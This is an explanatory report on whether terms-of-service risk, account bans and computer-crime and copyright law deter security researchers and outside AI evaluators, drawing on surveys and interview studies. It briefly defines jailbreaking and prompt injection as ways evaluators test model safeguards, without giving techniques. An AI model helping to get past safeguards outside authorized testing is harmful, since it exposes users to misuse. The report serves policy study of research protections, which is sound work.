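# Evidence that terms-of-service risk deters AI and security research

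## Terms of service, account bans and how they could deter research

Terms-of-service risk is the chance that a researcher who tests a company's product will break the contract for using it and be penalized. It mainly affects security researchers and AI evaluators. Security researchers look for flaws in software, devices and websites that an attacker could exploit. AI evaluators are people outside the developer who test an AI system for flaws, often by red teaming, which means imitating an adversary. Companies have a reason to restrict such tests, since a criminal and a researcher may take the same steps. Critics reply that the threat of a penalty also stops work that would have made the products safer. It is hard to measure how often that happens, because there is little record of studies that were never run.

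### What the contracts forbid

Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a product or online service. AI companies add a usage policy, the part of the terms that lists forbidden uses of their models. It is usually on a separate web page but still binds the user. For example, OpenAI's *Education terms*, which govern teachers' accounts, incorporate the company's usage policies by reference, so a teacher who breaks those policies also breaks the contract.

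Ordinary AI testing conflicts with these policies because evaluators test a safeguard by trying to get past it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent to someone who claims to be a chemistry teacher. The evaluator has to ask, probably in several hundred wordings, and asking violates the policies even if the chatbot refuses every time.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards." Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the guardrails without prior authorization, and gives as examples jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions) and prompt injection (inserting instructions that override the model's own). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also prohibits getting around safety filters.

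All three companies can permit testing that their terms otherwise forbid. OpenAI may grant named partners exceptions case by case, sometimes on written terms. Anthropic can authorize the work, and it runs programs through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Google may make exceptions on scientific grounds. But an evaluator who needs permission has to tell the company about the study and wait for an answer, and the company can refuse, which is a real drawback for someone whose findings may embarrass it.

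Researchers may also struggle to tell which work the terms allow. OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing but, in the same document, permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits meant to stop customers from training rival models. A benchmark that counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests could fall under either clause. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies had clauses against platform abuse, which often covered breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit published kinds of research on how easily users can break guardrails. They also describe wording so vague, and updates so irregular, that researchers must guess what a company meant. They studied the documents closely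 but did no interviews, so their evidence doesn't show how researchers respond to the terms.

### The account ban

The more likely penalty is an account ban, in which the company temporarily or permanently suspends or closes a user's account. The company doesn't need a court's approval to do this. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user, or to slow, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a violation. OpenAI warns that users who break its rules may lose access or face other penalties, and it lets them appeal. Google describes a more gradual process on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* support page, where it says it notifies users of a confirmed violation and reserves further consequences for repeated ones.

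Companies use automated tools to help find violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes classifiers, blocklists and other tools that flag accounts for assessment. An evaluator who sends a model thousands of harmful prompts in a week is likely to look much like an attacker to a classifier. This could deter evaluators, because a sensible one would expect a higher chance of a ban, whatever the company's attitude to research.

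The harm a ban does depends on what else the researcher uses the account for. A casual user can switch to another chatbot, but a laboratory may have four or five projects running on the same model, most of them unrelated to safety testing, and a ban caused by one can stop the rest. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new or existing account. It also prohibits other customers from giving access to a banned person or organization, so a colleague who lends a login breaks the policy too.

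Researchers who study social media platforms have faced threats to disable their personal accounts, and early researchers on generative AI have begun to receive similar threats, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025).

### The legal claim

The other penalty is legal action, which is much rarer but can be very serious. The company may sue or, at the extreme, the researcher may face a criminal charge. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) notes that companies that discover a breach of their terms more often disable the account than sue. Damages for a minor breach are small, and suing individuals can hurt a company's reputation. Still, the guide warns that a company will occasionally sue even when it expects to lose, to deter others or to keep an embarrassing story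 from coming out.

The simplest route is contract: the company argues that the researcher accepted the terms and then broke them. According to Park and Albert, U.S. courts are less willing to enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms than negotiated agreements, but a person who has opened an account will find it hard to deny having accepted them. A bug bounty, in which a company pays for reports of flaws, gives no protection by itself. For that the company must add a safe harbor, a promise that protects good-faith research from legal claims, account bans or both. (Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a manner designed to avoid harm.)

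The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the U.S. law against accessing computers without authorization, is a more frightening legal risk because it carries both civil and criminal liability, with prison terms of up to ten years for some violations. U.S. courts long disagreed about whether a person with a valid login could violate the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. If they could, breaking the terms of service might be a federal crime.

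The Supreme Court took up that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used valid credentials to search a police database for a license plate in return for money, which broke department policy. The majority held that he did not violate the CFAA. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular file, folder or database within it, and a bad motive does not make permitted access a violation. The majority added that the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens", including people who use a pseudonym on Facebook. An evaluator who types a jailbreak into an ordinary chat window from an account in good standing would seem to have authorized access under this test.

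In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too. This baffled the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who pointed out in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) that the Court had just overturned a conviction because only policy, not technology, had limited the defendant. Park and Albert think contract terms alone are unlikely to make access unauthorized, but they cite courts that found access unauthorized where a company had also sent a cease-and-desist letter. If that is right, an account ban can add to legal risk, because a researcher who continues through a second account after a ban is in a weaker legal position than one the company never banned.

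In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its press release, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, also states that violating an access restriction in terms of service is not enough, by itself, for a federal charge. The previous policy advised only that prosecution "may not be warranted" in such cases. But the department defines the protected research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and an evaluator who studies racial bias or bad medical advice may wonder whether that counts. Park and Albert point out that the policy does not bind courts. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it also does not affect civil suits under the CFAA or state computer crime laws.

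Copyright law is a third source of legal risk for researchers. Section 1201 of the U.S. Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. According to Park and Albert, most courts apply it even when someone circumvents a measure for a purpose that copyright law allows. A temporary exemption, broadened in 2021, permits circumvention done solely for good-faith security research. The Librarian of Congress renewed it in 2024 but refused a separate exemption for research on AI.

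Section 1201's security exemption fits research on home routers better than research on chatbots. It covers work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the work. A hosted AI model runs on the company's servers, so the exemption would not cover an evaluator who lacks the company's permission. Section 1201 also applies only to measures that control access to a copyrighted work, and it is unclear whether a filter on a chatbot's answers does that.

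The main statute in the United Kingdom is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits its basic offense by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Parliament passed the Act without a defense for good-faith research, so British researchers depend on the owner's consent and on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

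Even a researcher who has dealt with all of these may still face risk under anti-fraud law. Xiao and colleagues had planned a study of commercial systems that check internet users' ages. They designed it to avoid any unauthorized access, but it still required them to feed the systems false data, which raised questions under anti-fraud law. They argue that the same problem affects many audits of AI systems, since an evaluator often has to pretend to be someone else. Because fraud can be a crime, they reject the common belief that only civil claims still threaten this kind of work.

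### Chilling effects

A chilling effect is the loss of legitimate, useful activity because people fear a penalty, even one that may never come. The classic analysis is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer argues that because courts make mistakes and nobody can be sure in advance how they will apply a rule, even people whose speech is lawful run some risk of punishment, besides the expense of a defense. People who dislike that risk give up speech that the law allows. Schauer sees this loss of lawful speech as the harm, and does not object to rules deterring unlawful speech, which is their purpose.

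Schauer's argument applies to AI research only with an adjustment. Schauer's speaker is innocent and fears that a court will get it wrong. An evaluator who jailbreaks a model without permission has quite possibly broken the usage policy, so the company could close the account without making a mistake. The evaluator does not know whether the company will notice or care, or whether a court would treat the breach as anything worse than a breach of the terms. That is why the definition above refers to legitimate and useful activity rather than lawful activity. A company can therefore accept everything Schauer wrote and still maintain that its policy deters only what it was meant to deter. The reply has to be that the research is valuable, which Schauer's argument does not show.

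Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar who has also studied chilling effects empirically, argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that conformity explains them better than fear of legal punishment does. In his account, people who are uncertain how to act follow what others do, or what they suppose others approve of. Chilling effects therefore include tamer, more conventional behavior as well as silence. For example, a doctoral student who has never opened a usage policy might pick another topic after noticing that nobody in the department jailbreaks commercial models. A survey question about fear of lawsuits would not detect this effect.

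The two accounts also imply different remedies. If Schauer is right, clearer rules and firm promises of protection should bring research back by reducing the risk. On Penney's account, a promise that few people hear about will do little until researchers see their colleagues relying on it. Each account may be partly right, but about different people.

Whatever its cause, deterrence takes several forms. Researchers may drop a study altogether. They may also delay it while a university lawyer reads the terms or a company considers a request for access, and by the time the study appears, the company may have replaced the model. Sometimes they narrow it, for instance by testing a hundred mild prompts when they had wanted to test ten thousand severe ones. They may finish the study but withhold the results, or share them only with the company. If they publish anonymously, the finding gets out,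 but they lose the credit and others have a harder time questioning them. Or they may study another system, typically a model whose weights anyone can download and run without an account. This last form is easy to underrate because a paper still appears and the field looks healthy, even though the research no longer covers the product that the public uses.

### A simple decision rule

The two penalties can be put into one calculation. Let V be the value of a study to the researcher and C its ordinary cost in time and money. For each penalty, let p be the probability that the researcher assigns to it and L the size of the loss. Then the study goes ahead if

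V > C + (p × L for an account ban) + (p × L for a legal claim).

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a study is worth 10 and takes 4 to run. The researcher estimates a 5% chance of a ban, which would mean a loss of 60 because other projects need the account. That adds an expected loss of 3. The researcher also estimates a 0.5% chance of a legal claim with a loss of 1,000, which adds 5. The total is 12, more than the study is worth, so the researcher drops it. Without the fear of a legal claim, the total would be 7 and the study would go ahead.

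The study would also go ahead, though narrowly, if the researcher feared the claim but not the ban, since the total would then be 9. Neither fear alone is enough to stop this study, so neither can be singled out as the real deterrent, and a company could rescue the study by removing either one. If the study were worth only 8, a promise not to sue would still save it, because the total would fall to 7, but a promise not to ban would leave the total at 9 and the study would not go ahead.

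With the other figures in the example fixed, the researcher drops the study once the perceived chance of a claim reaches 0.3%. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.5% chance, especially when so few cases have reached a court. If the true chance were 0.05%, a well-informed researcher would count the legal risk as 0.5 and the total as 7.5, and would run the study. The researcher in the example drops it because of a mistaken belief, but everyone else loses as much as if the belief had been true.

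The rule treats the researcher as the one who decides, but often a university or employer does. Park and Albert observe that institutions tend to avoid legal risk even when the activity is probably lawful and unlikely to lead to a suit. An institution's lawyer who would have to deal with the loss of 1,000, and who gets little of the gain of 10, will say no at a much lower probability of that loss. The rule also counts only the study's value to the researcher. A flaw that earns its finder one conference paper may matter a great deal to millions of users, but the rule counts their interest only as far as the researcher cares about them.

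## Surveys of security researchers

In several surveys, security researchers have described how legal risk affects their work. They have faced that risk for much longer than AI evaluators have. The surveys measure different responses, such as avoiding a product, hesitating to report a flaw, or worrying but continuing the research. It is easy to misreport the percentage for any one of these as the share of researchers whom the law deters.

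### Leaving a product alone

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports the most careful of these surveys, along with an experiment in which researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test their products. The team wanted to answer the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, which had argued during a review of exemptions to DMCA section 1201 that supporters of a security exemption offered very little evidence that the law deterred researchers from good-faith testing.

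The team searched public archives of mailing lists about security flaws for respondents, dropped people they knew were not researchers, such as well-known journalists, and invited the remaining 1,369. Of these, 158 opened the survey, 139 said that they studied security vulnerabilities, and 110 continued past that question. Those 110 are 8% of the people invited, and nobody knows how the other 92% would have answered. The invitation described a study of the "challenges faced by security vulnerability researchers" and did not mention the law, so people with a legal grievance had no special reason to take part.

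The team also concealed the questionnaire's purpose, because respondents can guess the hoped-for answer if a survey opens by asking whether fear of a lawsuit has ever stopped their work. Each person saw five statements in random order, each giving a reason for having decided not to study a target. Four were decoys: the product was not popular, the work would take too long, or the researcher lacked access to relevant data or computing infrastructure. The fifth, which the team was interested in, was about "concerns with legal challenges." Respondents rated each statement on a slider from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and they had to click every slider, even to leave it in the middle.

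Over 38% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them decide against a target. Respondents strongly agreed with this statement 1.5 times as often as they did with the decoys on average (p = 0.034). If legal concerns were no different from the decoys, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. For 14% of respondents, the legal statement was the only one of the five they strongly agreed with.

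The comparison is useful because some people will agree with almost any reason for not having done something. Nearly a quarter of respondents, about 26 people, strongly agreed with the legal statement, so the average decoy must have drawn about 17. That difference of about nine people makes the comparison less decisive than the ratio suggests. The decoys also describe real obstacles to research, so it would be wrong to subtract them from the 38% as if they were noise. The comparison supports the conclusion that legal concerns rule out targets at least as often as ordinary obstacles like time and equipment do.

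Slightly more people also strongly disagreed with the legal statement (40) than with the decoys (35.5 on average). The team therefore tested whether legal concerns divide researchers more sharply than other obstacles. Levene's test, which compares how widely two sets of answers are spread, showed a clear difference between the legal statement and the decoys combined (p < 0.001). The results were weaker against individual decoys, with p-values from 0.009 to 0.052. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, showed no significant difference. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspect that it missed the effect because the answers differed only at the extremes. That is plausible, since the test is weak at the extremes, but with 110 respondents the difference may also be small.

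If the division is real, it fits the decision rule given earlier. Two researchers studying the same product under the same law can stand to lose very different amounts, depending on who employs them and who would pay their lawyer, so an average level of concern would describe neither of them well.

In the survey, 49.1% of respondents said they had at some time feared legal action over their research. Only those respondents were asked whether the fear had prevented them from engaging in a project or prompted them to modify one, and 52.7% of them said yes. That is about 29 people, or about 26% of all respondents. The figure combines abandoning a study with modifying one, and a modification could be as small as getting written consent.

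The two sets of answers do not match well. Among people who said they had never feared legal action, a quarter still agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Of those who had feared it, 30.9% disagreed, so they seem to have gone ahead anyway. Some respondents may have set the slider carelessly. But a researcher who has always avoided a litigious router maker, for example, may not experience this as fear. Penney's account of chilling effects as conformity would predict such answers. Respondents who avoided targets without reporting fear never saw the follow-up question, so the 26% excludes them.

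The share of respondents deterred by the law depends on how deterrence is counted. About a fifth both agreed with the slider statement and said that fear had stopped or changed a project, while about 45% did at least one of these. The headline figure of 38% lies between the two, and there is no strong reason to prefer it to either.

All of these figures count people rather than studies. The questions didn't specify a time period, so someone who passed over one product in an entire career would give the same answer as someone who does so every month. The answers are also old, as the team published them four years before *Van Buren* and five years before the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Either event may have reduced researchers' fear.

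In free-text answers, more than 15 people described giving up research on particular targets. One avoided the products of companies that threaten researchers, and another made checking for likely legal consequences a step in choosing any project. Others had already found something when they stopped. One "sat on a vuln for a decade" and another destroyed the notes and moved on to other work. Several published anonymously, in one case by passing the data to a journalist. They gave up the credit, but the public still got the information, so a count of lost findings should exclude these cases.

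### After a threat arrives

In the 2017 survey, 22% of respondents (24 people) had received a threat of legal action because of their research, and two had been defendants in court. Half of the 24 strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, about twice the rate among all respondents. The threats may have made them more cautious. Alternatively, some researchers may work on products whose makers are quick to threaten legal action, which would expose them to more threats and give them more reason to avoid targets. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

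Some respondents removed files or a product's name after being threatened, but one decided that the threat "was meant to scare me into shutting up" and did the opposite. Another described emails with veiled threats that cited violations of licensing terms and conditions. This is the only published answer in which a contract was the grounds for a threat.

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a more recent pilot survey, which ran from December 20, 2025 to January 18, 2026 and drew 112 responses, 90 from security researchers and 22 from journalists. "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist who runs DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker is a journalist who writes a cybersecurity newsletter. They advertised the survey on their own sites and on social media as being about threats. They acknowledge that this was likely to attract people who had received threats, and they were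 mildly surprised that 23% of respondents had not.

Doe and Whittaker's report gives two figures for legal threats, 69% of respondents and about half. They seem to differ because only the 86 people who had reported a threat of any kind were asked about legal ones. The report also gives separate rates of 52% for researchers and 55% for journalists, which come to 59 people, or 69% of those 86 and 53% of all 112 respondents. The lower figure is therefore the right one for the whole sample, and even that includes threats made to a respondent's employer.

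The 2017 survey had already asked security researchers whether they had received legal threats, although Doe and Whittaker believe their 2026 survey is the first to assess how often this happens. The results, 22% in 2017 and 52% in 2026, do not show that threats have more than doubled, because the 2026 announcement asked for people's experience of legal trouble, which the 2017 invitation did not mention. The 2026 question also included threats to employers, which the 2017 question did not cover.

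Of those who had received a legal threat, 63% said they had never retracted or changed their work because of one. Doe and Whittaker find this encouraging, and it does count against the idea that legal threats usually succeed in changing research. But the remaining 37%, about 22 people, did retract or change something. Some said their employer had made the decision because it did not want to fight a lawsuit, or that they had no lawyer to defend them. One researcher, who delayed publication, wrote that the company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation." These responses fit the institutional caution that Park and Albert describe, and suggest that surveying researchers about their own willingness to resist threats may miss decisions made by their employers.

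Later in the questionnaire, 44% of all respondents (49 people) said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. This is compatible with the 63%, because a person can refuse to withdraw a finished report and then choose a safer subject for the next one. The 44% is a better measure of deterrence, because the question about retraction covers only work that existed when the threat arrived and misses studies that researchers never began.

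The survey covered threats from criminals as well as companies. Thirty-nine respondents had been threatened by criminals, 25 of them with violence to themselves or their families, and three people had armed police sent to their location on false pretenses. Doe and Whittaker asked whether "the fear of threats" had affected people's work, but did not separate fear of criminals from fear of legal action by companies. One respondent's organization refused for a while to mention a certain gang in public, which no change to terms of service would have prevented. At most 44% of this sample changed their work because they feared a company's lawyers, and the true share could be much lower.

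### Holding back a flaw already found

In 2015, the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, convened a process to improve how companies and researchers handle newly found security flaws. As part of that process, volunteers from companies, the research community and civil liberties groups wrote a survey on how researchers decide whether to disclose the flaws they find. They published the results as the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016).

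The group received 414 responses from security researchers, about half of them in the United States, and 285 from technology companies. It asked researchers which reasons for hesitation, if any, came to mind when they considered reporting a flaw they had discovered. They could select any number of seven reasons, and the most common, selected by 60%, was concern about being threatened with legal action.

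People have described this result more strongly than the survey question supports. The report's summary presents the threat of legal action as a reason that 60% of researchers might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), which announced the findings, states that a majority of researchers still fear legal repercussions. Respondents had agreed only that the thought of legal action occurs to them. When asked what they usually do with the flaws they find, just 4% (around 17 people) said they keep them to themselves. The vast majority said they report them to the company or to a third party that passes such reports on.

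The gap between 60% and 4% is the survey's most informative result, although the 4% is also an imperfect measure. Respondents had to choose the answer that best represented their usual behavior, so a researcher who reported nineteen flaws and hid the twentieth would count as someone who reports. The group concluded that legal fear is not a barrier as such but may cause researchers to depart from their normal practice. The survey also doesn't show whether legal fear affects what researchers choose to study, because the question asked respondents to imagine they had already found a flaw.

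The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group expected selection bias, because it had publicized the survey through the press, social media and personal networks, and people who had dealt with disclosure before were more likely to respond. It also warned that answers to its tick-all-that-apply questions were hard to interpret. For example, 54.7% of researchers said their communication with companies was mostly frustrating and 60.7% said it was mostly productive, so many must have ticked both, presumably with different companies in mind. The 60% who ticked legal threats may have been thinking of one bad experience.

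Companies that run bug bounties have also surveyed researchers about withheld flaws, and they have a commercial interest in the answers. HackerOne sells organizations a channel through which outsiders can report flaws, so a finding that hackers withhold flaws for lack of a safe or obvious way to report them would give organizations a reason to become customers. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, note that these companies' reports on hackers' motivations appear to be for marketing and that nobody has independently verified them.

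According to HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), nearly two-thirds of hackers had found a flaw and chosen not to report it. Thirty-eight percent attributed this to "threatening legal language" on the organization's website about the discovery of flaws, 21% to the lack of an obvious reporting channel, and 15% to the company having been unresponsive before. It is unclear whether the 38% is a share of all hackers surveyed or only of those who had withheld a flaw. If the latter, about a quarter of all respondents had withheld a flaw because of legal language.

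Legal language is less prominent in the companies' other published results. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) found that 50% of hackers had failed to report a flaw because there was no clear process or because of an earlier bad experience. In HackerOne's *Half of Security Professionals Choose Cybersecurity Risk Over Working with Ethical Hackers* (2023), the lack of a clear channel was the top reason for not reporting flaws. Bugcrowd, a competitor, reports that 65% of hackers have withheld a flaw because they saw no clear way to report it. The companies seem to have worded their questions differently, so these figures do not show that legal fear declined after 2020. They do suggest that much of the silence arises because companies seem unreceptive to reports.

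In an independent study, Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that mattered to them about bug bounties, which produced 54 factors after some merging. Another step had 159 hunters rate each factor on a seven-point scale. Among the challenges, legal threats ranked second from last in importance, well behind problems such as unresponsive staff and disputes over how serious a flaw was. On its face, this ranking is the strongest survey evidence against a large deterrent effect.

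The ranking is relative, however. Akgul and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each factor a worth, written π, such that the probability of a hunter rating factor j above factor k is

π(j) / (π(j) + π(k)).

A low worth means that hunters usually rated other challenges higher. It does not measure how many hunters had avoided a target, and a hunter can be seriously worried by legal threats but still rate unanswered emails as worse. The sample is a bigger limitation. The team contacted 586 people who had recently made a public report through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and most of the 159 responses probably came from that group. They test products whose owners have invited them to, often under a safe harbor, so they presumably worry less about lawsuits than researchers with no invitation. Hunters in the study did value safe harbors, so the low ranking may partly reflect how well such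 promises work. Researchers who gave up because of legal risk would not have been in the sample.

### British surveys on the Computer Misuse Act

In the United Kingdom, the main surveys come from the CyberUp Campaign, which wants Parliament to add a defense for good-faith research to the Computer Misuse Act. Computer Weekly reports that the campaigners include representatives of security companies such as NCC Group and Trend Micro, which would gain from the change. The campaign was still pressing for it in April 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026).

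*Time for reform?* (2020) reports a 31-question survey that the CyberUp Campaign and techUK, a technology trade association, circulated through their own newsletters, mailing lists and social media. Of the 46 responses, 11 were on behalf of organizations. Eighty percent of respondents had worried about breaking the law while researching flaws or investigating attackers. Among individual researchers, 58% said the UK's Computer Misuse Act had been a barrier to them or their colleagues. That is about 20 people at most, since no more than 35 respondents were individuals, and several could have been referring to the same incident because the question included colleagues.

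The more valuable part of that survey tested what people thought the Act forbids. Of the respondents, 28% thought that vulnerability research on a product whose maker has no published disclosure policy would breach the Act, 38% thought it would not, and about a third were unsure. Yet 59% had said that they and their colleagues firmly understood what the Act allows. The small, self-selected sample matters less here because these people deal with the Act at work and probably know it better than most. If they disagree about whether an ordinary research project is a crime, researchers must often overestimate or underestimate their legal risk.

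CyberUp Campaign's *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023) had 79 respondents, but far fewer answered the relevant questions. Of the 25 people who answered one question, 15 (60%) called the Computer Misuse Act a barrier to their work. Of 14 threat intelligence researchers, who study attackers and their methods, 10 (71%) were at least occasionally concerned about breaching the Act inadvertently.

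Unlike the others, the same survey tried to count studies rather than people. Respondents said that they had dropped or never begun about a third of their threat intelligence investigations over concerns about the Act, and had halted over a third of their vulnerability research. These numbers would be the best measure of lost work in any of the surveys if they were reliable, but the CyberUp Campaign does not say how many people supplied them. It reports between 12 and more than 5,000 investigations a month per respondent, with an average of 20. An ordinary mean cannot be that low with so few respondents, so the campaign must have calculated the average in some other way, which it does not explain. Threat intelligence also often involves examining a criminal's server without the criminal's permission, which is a different legal problem from testing a company's product.

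The campaign's own figures don't support its estimate that a better law would have at least tripled the benefits of British vulnerability research. If researchers halted a third of their work, they completed two-thirds, so restoring the rest would increase the total by half. The campaign also estimated that the Act puts up to £3 billion of revenue at risk. It found that 6 of 20 respondents had lost contracts or customers, applied that 30% to the entire industry, and seems to have counted all the revenue of the affected firms.

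All the respondents supported a new legal defense, but this probably reflects who took part more than what British security researchers think in general. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp launches 2024 Cyber Industry Survey on updating the Computer Misuse Act* (2024) asked for help in giving the new government "clear, up-to-date and indisputable evidence" to convince decision-makers of the need for reform. Someone who had never had trouble with the Act would have had little reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

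### Which surveys asked about terms of service

None of these surveys reports how many researchers avoided, delayed or hid work because it would break a product's terms of service. HackerOne's question about legal language on websites comes closest, but that language might be a contract, a warning or a disclosure policy. The surveys also report nothing about account bans, the more likely penalty for an AI evaluator, so they inform only the legal-claim part of the earlier decision rule.

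| Survey | Sample | Question | Result | Asked about terms of service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 security researchers | Did legal concerns make you decide not to study a target? | Over 38% agreed | No |
| Same survey | Same 110; follow-up only for those who had feared legal action | Did that fear stop or change a project? | 52.7% of those asked, about 26% of all | No |
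| NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, 2016 | 414 security researchers | What makes you hesitate to report a flaw? | 60% ticked possible legal threats | No, though one option mentioned license violations among other things |
| *The 2020 Hacker Report* | HackerOne users | Why did you not report a flaw? | 38% blamed threatening legal language | Nearly: legal language on the organization's website |
| Akgul and colleagues, 2023 | 159 bug hunters | How important is each challenge? | Legal threats second from the bottom | No result reported |
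| CyberUp Campaign and techUK, 2020 | 46 UK professionals, at most 35 for this question | Has the Computer Misuse Act been a barrier to you or your colleagues? | 58% said yes | No result reported |
| CyberUp Campaign, 2023 | 79 UK professionals, 25 for this question | Is the Act a barrier to your work? | 60% said yes | No result reported |
| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists | Has the fear of threats ever affected your work? | 44% said yes, counting criminal threats | No |

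## Interviews with security researchers

Interviews can provide details that are mostly missing from a survey's count of researchers who say the law deters them, including what they were working on, who advised them and what became of the flaws they had found. The most detailed interviews are in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), which appeared at USENIX Security, an academic conference. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a U.S. non-profit that works on internet policy, published an earlier set in 2018.

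### Who took part

Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight lawyers and other professionals who have together helped thousands of researchers in legal trouble. The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers.

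In *Research on legal risk experiences*, a post on disclose.io's online forum, Park sought participants who had experienced legal risk under U.S. or UK law. Park welcomed both good and bad experiences, including cases where someone had thought seriously about the risk but nothing more had happened. Someone replied on behalf of disclose.io and offered to help find participants.

The wording of the post probably helped by attracting some people with undramatic stories. It would not have attracted researchers who never think about the law, or Penney's conformists, who choose a conventional topic without asking themselves why. Researchers who left the field years ago are also unlikely to read a forum about it.

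These 36 people were chosen for their experience of legal risk, so the percentage of them who were deterred cannot show how common deterrence is among security researchers. If 12 of them had abandoned a project, for example, that would be a third of the group, but nobody knows whether people with such experience make up a tenth of security researchers or most of them. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) accept this limit in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, a summary of the study for the website Lawfare, and describe their data as qualitative. Interviews can establish that deterrence happens, since a few credible accounts are enough, and how it happens, since participants can describe events in order and give their reasons.

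For CDT's smaller study, Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them academics. According to CDT's announcement, quoted in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018), they asked what the researchers considered when starting a project and whether threats had chilled their own work or their colleagues'. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* explains that a few initial participants suggested others, and that all participants could describe the experiences of people they knew. Recruiting by referral is a sensible way to reach people who guard their privacy, but people who recommend one another may share a view of the law, and two of them could describe the same colleague's experience.

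Both teams wanted the law to change. When CDT (2017) announced its interviews, it already hoped to end the project with legislative proposals "to reduce the chill on security research." Park and Thomas offer their findings as support for policy reform. This may have affected which accounts the teams chose to emphasize, but it is no reason to doubt what participants told them.

### What researchers gave up

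Park and Thomas's participants described abandoning projects, withholding findings and avoiding whole areas of research because of legal risk. One withdrew a conference talk: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Another said the risk made life painful and was driving them away from their research area.

Leaving a research area is probably the most harmful of these responses and the hardest to detect. The loss includes every later study the researcher would have done there, even the legally safe ones, whereas the work behind a withdrawn talk still exists and a few colleagues have usually heard about it. Surveys of working security researchers will tend to miss people who have left.

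The interviews also help explain why researchers take weak legal threats seriously. Pisaniello and colleagues report that a threat can be highly disruptive and costly even if its legal basis is doubtful and the company never follows through. One participant, threated over research done in graduate school, expected to be "sued into oblivion" and was too frightened to eat. The probability of a legal claim in the decision rule given earlier should therefore include the chance of a threat that never reaches court. The 2017 survey found that threats are much more common than lawsuits.

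A few participants had been through much worse. One emailed people to warn them about a security incident, and law enforcement officers arrived with machine guns. Another spent many months in jail. According to disclose.io, courts convicted more than one participant and later overturned the convictions. We can learn little from these cases about what happens to someone who breaks a usage policy. They may still affect people who have only heard about them, because much of what researchers know about legal risk is what Pisaniello and colleagues call professional "folklore." Even lawyers who had helped hundreds of researchers told the team that they lacked a complete picture, so a researcher who overestimates the risk would have trouble finding anyone who could correct them.

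Participants also described a growing number of politically motivated threats, particularly against social computing research, which includes studies of online platforms. One described a university that closed entire research programs and laid off researchers under political pressure. No company's safe harbor would have prevented those closures and layoffs, so not everything these interviews describe is an effect of terms of service.

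### Contracts as the most cited risk

Park and Thomas's participants cited contract law far more often than any other area of legal risk. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Participants said that essential research often risks violating a system's terms of service, and that some terms restrict both independent study of the system and the reporting of results.

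*Van Buren* and the 2022 Department of Justice policy both reduced the risk of a CFAA charge against someone who logs in with valid credentials, but neither prevents a company from suing for breach of contract. AI evaluators who test a commercial chatbot have normally accepted its terms, so they still face the risk of such a suit, which is the risk that security researchers cite most.

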